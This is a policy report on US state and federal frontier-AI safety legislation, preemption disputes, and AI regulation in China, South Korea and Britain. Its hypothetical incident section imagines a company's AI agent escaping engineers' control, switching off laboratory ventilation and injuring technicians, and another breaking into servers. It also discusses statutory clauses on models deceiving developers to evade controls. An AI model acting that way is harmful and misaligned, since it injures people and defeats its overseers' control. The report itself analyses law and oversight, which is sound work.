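Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. He said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. The act uses the same definitions as the California and New York laws and adds a compulsory yearly audit.

The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. It must give the auditor all material reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may require auditors to read documents on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

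This audit is a much better check than a company's own word, but the auditor examines whether the company followed the law and whether its internal controls work, and doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe. A company that faithfully follows a lax framework could pass.

A mid-2025 version of California's SB 53 also required audits, but only from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators later removed the requirement. Illinois legislators kept their audit requirement after negotiation. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency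 agency.

### What survived

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California | RAISE, New York (as amended) | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped | Not included | Not included |
| Outside audits | Required | Added, then removed | In an early draft, then removed | Required yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Safety staff only | In an early draft, then removed | Safety staff only |
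| Duties for computing providers | Customer checks | Dropped | Not included | Not included |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus costly modified versions | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of covered models | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |

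No state has revived the shutdown requirement, although being able to shut a model down is the most direct protection against losing control of it. New York's law doesn't include whistleblower protection, but this probably matters less than it seems, because most of the leading developers' safety staff work in California.

Other states are further behind. Massachusetts has a bill similar to SB 53, and Michigan has one that would require audits but let developers decide whether to report incidents. Virginia passed a law in 2026 directing a commission to study independent verification of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

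### Terms and start dates

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Report of a critical incident | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
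| Ownership and contact statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who sues for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| State's first summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

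Commentaries differ on some of these terms. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. CSIS gives January 2027, which is when the first annual reports by state agencies fall due. The reporting period in the Illinois statute is 72 hours, though CSIS gives 15 days. The statute applies its 2028 date only to frameworks and audits, though McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives that date for release reports. Developers would therefore be wise to publish release reports from January 2027.

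A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, hires an auditor and files the two ownership statements will meet nearly all the requirements of these three laws with one set of procedures. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws, which is a fair complaint about state AI legislation in general but not about these three. Each law also lets a developer meet the incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal rule, if the state approves one. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires audits.

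### One incident under three laws

Suppose a developer had revenue of $600 million in 2027, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and sells access to it in all three states. On 1 March 2028, one of the company's own agents running on the model gets out of its engineers' control and switches off the ventilation in a laboratory, injuring two technicians. The company learns the cause the same day.

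The company is above both thresholds, so it is a large frontier developer in all three states. It should already have published a framework and a release report, sent the states its summaries of internal risk, and filed its ownership statements in New York and Illinois. It should also be arranging its first Illinois audit. A loss of control that injures someone is a critical safety incident under all three statutes. The company must report it to New York's financial regulator, and to the emergency agency and attorney general in Illinois, by 4 March, and to California by 16 March. If the agent is still out of control and could kill someone, the company must warn the police or another suitable authority by 2 March.

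None of the three laws specifically requires the company to switch the model off or tell the public. But the company must explain in its framework how it responds to critical incidents, and it must follow that framework. If it promised in the framework to suspend a model after an injury, it has to do so.

If the company reports nothing, and this is its first violation, each state can seek up to $1 million. The total of $3 million is 0.5 per cent of its revenue, whereas the EU's maximum of 3 per cent would be $18 million. The state penalties are trivial for the largest developers. A state could allege several violations at once, but the statutes don't explain how to count them.

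If the company's revenue were $400 million instead, it would still have to report the incident, but it would face no fine under these laws for failing to, because they penalize only large developers for missing reports.

When the agent hurts nobody but breaks into another company's servers and copies some files, the developer must report this only if the damage amounts to a catastrophe or the model deceived the developer to get around its controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's duty to report the Hugging Face break-in would probably depend on this deception clause. New York's original bill was much better. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the escape of model weights and the critical failure of technical controls,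 if these gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The amendments removed those near misses from the definition, although they are the incidents officials most need to hear about before a disaster.

### Compliance so far

Only California's law was in force in 2026, and outsiders can check only part of what it requires. Companies post their frameworks and release reports online. Incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public can't see how many have been filed. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send legislators and the governor a yearly report on the incidents, without naming companies. A handful of incident reports could mean that few incidents met the law's narrow definition or that companies failed to report them, so the office will need to explain how it looked for unreported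 incidents.

The public documents give mixed evidence of the laws' effect. Several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge a month after SB 53 took effect. SB 53 allows a company to weaken its commitments in this way as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

The number of companies the law covers is uncertain. CSIS, using Epoch AI's data from May 2026, counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The true number is probably higher, because developers often don't disclose their training compute and the legal total includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The state doesn't require companies to declare their compute, so a developer just over the threshold could stay silent and officials might not notice.

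Only California's attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53, and must do so by filing a civil suit. A suit would be public, but an informal warning to a company need not be.

### Why these laws passed

CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California is good evidence for this, since the governor vetoed Senator Wiener's 2024 bill but signed his 2025 bill, which dropped the shutdown duty and the broad liability. Governor Hochul's rewriting of New York's RAISE Act also supports the conclusion. However, the California governor's expert report had also changed the politics between the two bills, and one veto doesn't show which provision caused it.

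At the end of May 2026, Illinois legislators passed a bill with sponsors from both parties that included an audit requirement California and New York had both dropped. Anthropic's restriction of its Mythos model weeks earlier may have helped the bill pass, and the delay of audits to 2028 probably did too. California and New York legislators had to moderate their bills to pass them, but given what Illinois passed, they may have conceded more than they needed to.

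The laws may have passed because they mostly require what companies already did. California's legislators partly agreed, writing in SB 53's findings that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry practice and that the problem was inconsistent reporting. For Anthropic or OpenAI, complying with much of the law means putting existing documents in order.

California's law requires more change from careless companies. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, it broke only a voluntary commitment. A large developer could now be fined in California for doing the same, or for misleading the public about whether it was following its safety framework. The law also requires confidential reports on companies' internal use of their models, which goes beyond what most had promised.

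Under SB 53, the developer still decides how much danger is acceptable. Suppose a developer honestly reported to California in its quarterly summary that a model in internal use might escape its control, and that it had decided to accept the risk. If its framework allowed that decision, the developer would have complied with SB 53, and the Office of Emergency Services would have no power under the law to stop the model. Officials could pass on a report of a critical incident to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but they could act only under another law.

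## Congress and the attempts to block state laws

Congress could have given a federal official the power that these state laws lack, but its members spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing about whether states should be allowed to pass such laws. By December 2026, Congress had neither blocked the state laws nor replaced them.

### Floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further than the federal rule, or a floor, which lets stricter state rules stand. For example, if a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a loss of control, Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling. Congress can also block state laws without replacing them.

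The case for one national rule is that a model is the same product in every state. If fifty legislatures regulate it separately, companies must pay lawyers to deal with fifty sets of rules, and the strictest large state in effect decides for everyone. Scott Peters, a Democratic congressman, warned of a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office. This complaint is weak for frontier models, because the three state laws on them are nearly identical. Bullock argues more convincingly that only the federal government has the money, expertise and security clearances to supervise these companies properly.

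Opponents reply that the states have passed the only American statutes on frontier safety, and that Congress seldom updates its technology laws, so a weak federal ceiling could last for years. Their main complaint about the first attempts was that Congress would have removed state protections and offered nothing in exchange.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The clause spared laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, but replaced the rest with "essentially nothing", as Bullock puts it. The sponsors used the budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Senate rules exclude provisions with no real effect on the budget from such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal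 broadband money.

State officials from both parties objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the clause and then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise collapsed.

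Republican leaders tried again that autumn to add the ban to the defence bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes it every year. Trump publicly supported this. Negotiators could not agree on a federal standard to accompany the ban, and in December they left the ban out.

### The December order

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes the month as centred on executive action. The order told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose rules the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to some of the money left over from a federal broadband programme.

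A president cannot preempt state law by executive order. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument at every stage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law, for example because it conflicts with federal law or burdens trade between states. But Congress has passed no frontier AI law, so California's SB 53 has little federal law to conflict with.

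The task force had won no ruling against a state AI law by the end of November 2026. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not catastrophic risk. Colorado's legislature rewrote the law before any court ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the milder replacement on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that it removed important safety and testing requirements. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority.

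Colorado's retreat suggests that a lawsuit can weaken a law without a verdict, although the state's legislators were already reconsidering the law for their own reasons. Pressure may have worked in Utah too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a frontier AI bill that died in the state Senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator, so supporting AI regulation evidently didn't ruin his standing with Republican voters. New York and Illinois, which have Democratic governors, completed their laws despite the order.

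The White House sent Congress recommendations on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to write rules for AI. States would therefore have given up their laws without a new federal regulator to write replacements.

### The Great American AI Act

The first serious exchange came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had helped persuade Trahan.

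The draft would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its existing budget.

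Bullock thinks the federal half of the bargain was better than the state laws it resembled. Under the Illinois law, a developer chooses and pays its auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. The draft let CAISI license auditors, revoke their licences and write rules on conflicts of interest. It also let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards for safety frameworks. California has no such power, and Bullock complains that xAI meets California's requirements with a bare-bones document.

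But he judged the bill harmful as written. It was unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. The whistleblower section protected only people who reported breaches of federal law, although a company could create a catastrophic risk legally. His largest objection was to the freeze. No earlier federal law had used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could predict how courts would read it. The draft's definition of development also included choosing a model's training objectives, so the freeze might have blocked a state law requiring a company to train its chatbot to discourage suicide.

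Trahan's office acknowledged that the freeze would override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Neither law is about catastrophes. The office said that the frontier safety laws would be "federalized", which would also override them. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal duties, but federal lawyers could have put any state suit on hold by filing their own, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

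The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, whereas the state laws apply some duties to anyone who trains a large enough model. The draft would probably have removed the few duties that state laws place on a new laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". His group had already begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state.

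### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which kept only the parts on frontier safety. It sorts developers into three tiers, and those in higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents |
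| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass a yearly audit; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside body to assess safety continuously |

Counting spending as well as revenue brings in companies that have a lot of capital but sell little. The bill also makes loss of control a reportable incident even if no one is hurt, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). On this point it is clearly better than the state laws, which leave out most near misses.

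The outside body must judge whether a company's safeguards reach an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is more than California's legislature attempted, but the definition includes no figure, and a company that expects enormous benefits from its model could use them to justify a great deal of risk.

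The largest change from June was to let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if he finds in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing at which the government must justify the order, and then go to court. Disobeying an order can cost the company up to $10 million a day.

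The bill's procedure is a great improvement on the directive that shut down Anthropic's models in June, because officials would have to state their reasons and the conditions for lifting an order. It would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but an administration could still avoid it by describing its concern as an export problem.

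The new bill would override fewer state laws than the June draft, covering only rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But it dropped the whistleblower section and the three-year limit, so the ban would be permanent. Trahan's summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets, although the bill forbids "new" obligations, which could be read as sparing laws already in force. The bill was still before two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

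### The autumn in the Senate

By mid-September, after the summer's incidents had made the subject urgent, senators had several proposals. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, create a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm), and override state AI laws. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch". Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their own safety bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

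Bernie Sanders went furthest when he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. Their bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Sanders had earlier proposed a halt to building AI data centres until Congress required federal review of AI products before release. Neither bill has become law.

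None of these had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The chance to act before the November elections was already "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer without reaching the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

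Twenty advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September with the terms they would accept. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for safety standards that the government writes and enforces, compulsory independent audits, and federal minimum rules that states could exceed. The groups included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

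### Anthropic's draft bill

A month later Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. An Anthropic spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies" the company had advocated openly since June. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 counts as a catastrophe, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

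The thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is very different. The commerce secretary would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and the judge would give no weight to the expertise of the government or the outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

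In October, Hashim set out two other objections from critics. Evaluators could certify themselves without a licence or any standards to meet, and the Commerce Department could never set standards. The draft also overrode the state frontier laws and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Stronger rules would then need another act of Congress. Hashim noted that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thought AI might be fully improving itself within a year.

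Anthropic understandably wanted a judge involved, since the June directive had forced it to switch off two models. But the FRONTIER Act would protect a company from arbitrary orders without making officials win in court first. If a model may be helping someone build a weapon, a few weeks of litigation could be too long. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

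### Money

Companies spend heavily to influence these bills. In their federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying on all subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Much of Meta's total is unrelated to frontier AI.

Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, which favours one national rule, is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It said it raised $125 million in 2025, with major backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

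On the other side, Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First to support candidates who want AI safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's political arm $20 million in February 2026. The largest known donation on the safety side came from an AI company, so it is hard to describe the contest as industry against safety groups. In December, Hashim and colleagues relayed a forecast that AI money in the 2028 election would far exceed spending in 2026.

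Money alone explains little of what happened to preemption. The better-funded side tried to get state laws overridden and failed each time, although its money may have helped prevent federal rules.

### Three proposals at the end of 2026

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum instead of a maximum and let more protective state laws stand. That day Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released the outline of the SAFE AI Act, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents as bipartisan. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. None of the three proposals has become law.

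| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over a model | Government can block a dangerous one | Developer needs approval before release | Government can block one that seems unacceptably dangerous |
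| Stricter state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | One |

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the bills. Models would have to meet federal standards before a company could use them, even internally, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI development. A ban might be hard to enforce, because evaluators would have to distinguish a researcher using AI tools from an AI system doing the research.

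The sponsors changed their position on state law even though overriding those laws had been the point of federal legislation for over a year. The change also removed what Republicans and many companies most wanted from a deal. Obernolte, who helped write the first FRONTIER Act, had not signed on to the revised one, though Trahan said they were still talking.

### What Congress has enacted

Members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, by the Brennan Center's count, and none became law. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers a selection of bills from the next Congress. As of 3 August 2026, it listed one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them.

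Steptoe's list has 27 bills on civil liberties and consumer protection alone. Apart from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, only one other had passed either chamber. These counts exclude AI provisions in larger laws, such as defence bills, and most bills on any subject fail. Even so, the states passed 131 AI laws in 2024, and no federal statute yet imposes a safety duty on frontier developers.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed will lapse. The sponsors of the three proposals will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority, which makes another moratorium unlikely. A strong bill would still normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who opposes robust regulation. If the next Congress enacted the SAFE AI Act in July 2027, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures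 would take effect 18 months later, in January 2029.

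## China, the United Kingdom, South Korea and international agreements

China, South Korea and Britain do not closely fit the American or European pattern. China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, almost a year before the EU's AI Act came into force. South Korea passed a law covering the most powerful models in December 2024, before any American state did. Britain, which persuaded other governments to discuss catastrophic risk at Bletchley, has passed no such law.

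### What Chinese officials check

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Chinese ministries can write rules under existing statutes without a vote in the legislature. The regulator could also build on the system it had used since 2022 to register algorithms that recommend videos and news.

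Before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must assess its security and file the model with the regulator. A technical standard of February 2024 sets out the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and needs acceptable answers to 90 per cent. It also needs a set of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is asked. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions from a third set, of harmless questions, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

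Provincial officials review the results and pass them to the national regulator. A company can't lawfully launch such a service without this filing, so it works much like a licence. The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

The standard's 31 risks are mostly about what a chatbot says. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial misconduct, the rights of individuals, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Under the standard, companies should also watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

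A model can therefore pass the Chinese test and still be easy to misuse, as DeepSeek's models were in CAISI's jailbreak tests. CAISI tested downloaded copies, and DeepSeek may add filters to its own service. The measures also exempt research and any use that doesn't reach the Chinese public, so a developer could run a dangerous model internally without filing anything.

Later Chinese measures have dealt with catastrophic risk mainly through guidance. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata, which helps against fraud and fake news. An official AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons, but there are no fines for ignoring it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry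 alliance. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, China promised more standards and a pilot programme of AI ethics reviews, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

Chinese experts take the larger dangers of AI seriously. The Chinese-led group that assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference ranked crime, false information and attacks on critical systems as the most pressing risks because they already do harm. But for dangers that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommended testing systems before deployment, setting danger levels in advance and having a way to shut the systems down.

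China's regulator already has the legal power to stop a public launch, which neither CAISI nor the UK's AI Security Institute has, and it could add questions about pathogens to its pre-release test without a new law. Chinese developers have built the strongest models outside the United States under this system, so a compulsory check before release evidently doesn't ruin an industry. However, a question bank is a poor test of an AI agent, because the danger lies in what the agent does when given tools and time.

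### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, 13 months after the National Assembly passed it. Much of the act promotes the Korean AI industry or regulates particular uses, such as medical care and hiring. One article requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, maintain a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

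The government set the threshold by decree at 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's, and added other conditions, including how advanced the technology is and how severe its effects could be. When the act took effect, the ministry said it knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met all the conditions, so the duties initially applied to nobody.

The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a developer that skips its risk assessment only if the developer then disobeys an order to comply. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the first could come in January 2027 at the earliest.

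A grace period makes sense for the thousands of small firms that must now tell customers when they are dealing with AI, but it is harder to justify for the few frontier developers that already write safety frameworks for California and the EU. The ministry's power to order a company to stop or correct a violation probably matters more than the fine, since a foreign developer would have to comply or risk its Korean business.

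### Britain's missing bill

Rishi Sunak's government decided in March 2023 that it was too early to regulate the models behind products like ChatGPT. By February 2024 it accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable models, but it proposed none, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Labour went into the July 2024 election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said a Labour government would legally require companies to share test information, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

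The new government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, that it would seek to write such a law. A draft was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024. Some 20 months after the speech there was no bill and no consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*. The King's Speech of May 2026 didn't mention an AI bill (IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*), although SCL's *King’s Speech 2026* lists narrower measures affecting AI in other bills. Ritchie and colleagues think ministers may have feared losing American investment. Shortly before he became prime minister that summer, Andy Burnham didn't regard AI as a priority in itself, according to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*.

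Parliament soon pressed Burnham to regulate AI. On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single regulator with power to punish companies. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) explains that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block them. The committee wanted some high-risk systems to need approval in advance. More than 70 MPs and peers also asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

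The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued against legislating on the grounds that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil suit from the owners, which it can avoid by buying licences or training abroad. The photo agency Getty dropped its claim over the training of an image model for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Copyright law also doesn't address whether a model is safe.

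In November a second committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, halt its deployment or make developers report incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the AI Security Institute but notes that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when officials and a company disagree about a model's safety. Two days later the government replied to the human rights committee, stressing the role of existing specialist regulators.

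The best argument for inaction is that a British law would achieve little, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The EU reaches foreign companies by regulating what they sell in Europe, but Britain is a smaller market, and a company might release its models there later. The argument is weaker against rules on access to models and their internal use. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could cover some of its work before any product goes on sale. A legal right to test models would also let the institute keep testing if a company stopped cooperating.

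### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's position changed in late November, after the AI Security Institute sent him a letter about AI companies using AI to build their next models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported that month than in the previous six months combined (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

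He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
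- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third goes furthest, because Burnham told the MPs that the experts might be embedded in the companies' laboratories. The compact currently imposes no obligations. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered the institute's help in testing their models.

He wants agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, although he accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If ministers wait for the summit, a bill could hardly become law before 2028, about four years after Labour promised it. Waiting might avoid rules that clash with other countries', but Britain could legislate now on the first three guardrails,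 which are close to duties that the EU and some American states have already enacted.

The G20 will be difficult to persuade. In early September its members backed an American-led approach that favoured existing regulators over new AI watchdogs (TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026)), and the objectives in the G20 (2026) text are voluntary. Later that month Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" on global standards, hours after President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). But as of 22 September Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control (Wingate's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (2026)).

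### Treaties and UN bodies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. A country that ratifies the treaty must ensure its use of AI respects human rights and democracy, assess risks, and give people a way to challenge decisions. But each government chooses how to deal with private companies, and need not apply the treaty to national security or to most research on systems not yet in use. The treaty does not require countries to test frontier models. Britain had not ratified it by mid-November 2026.

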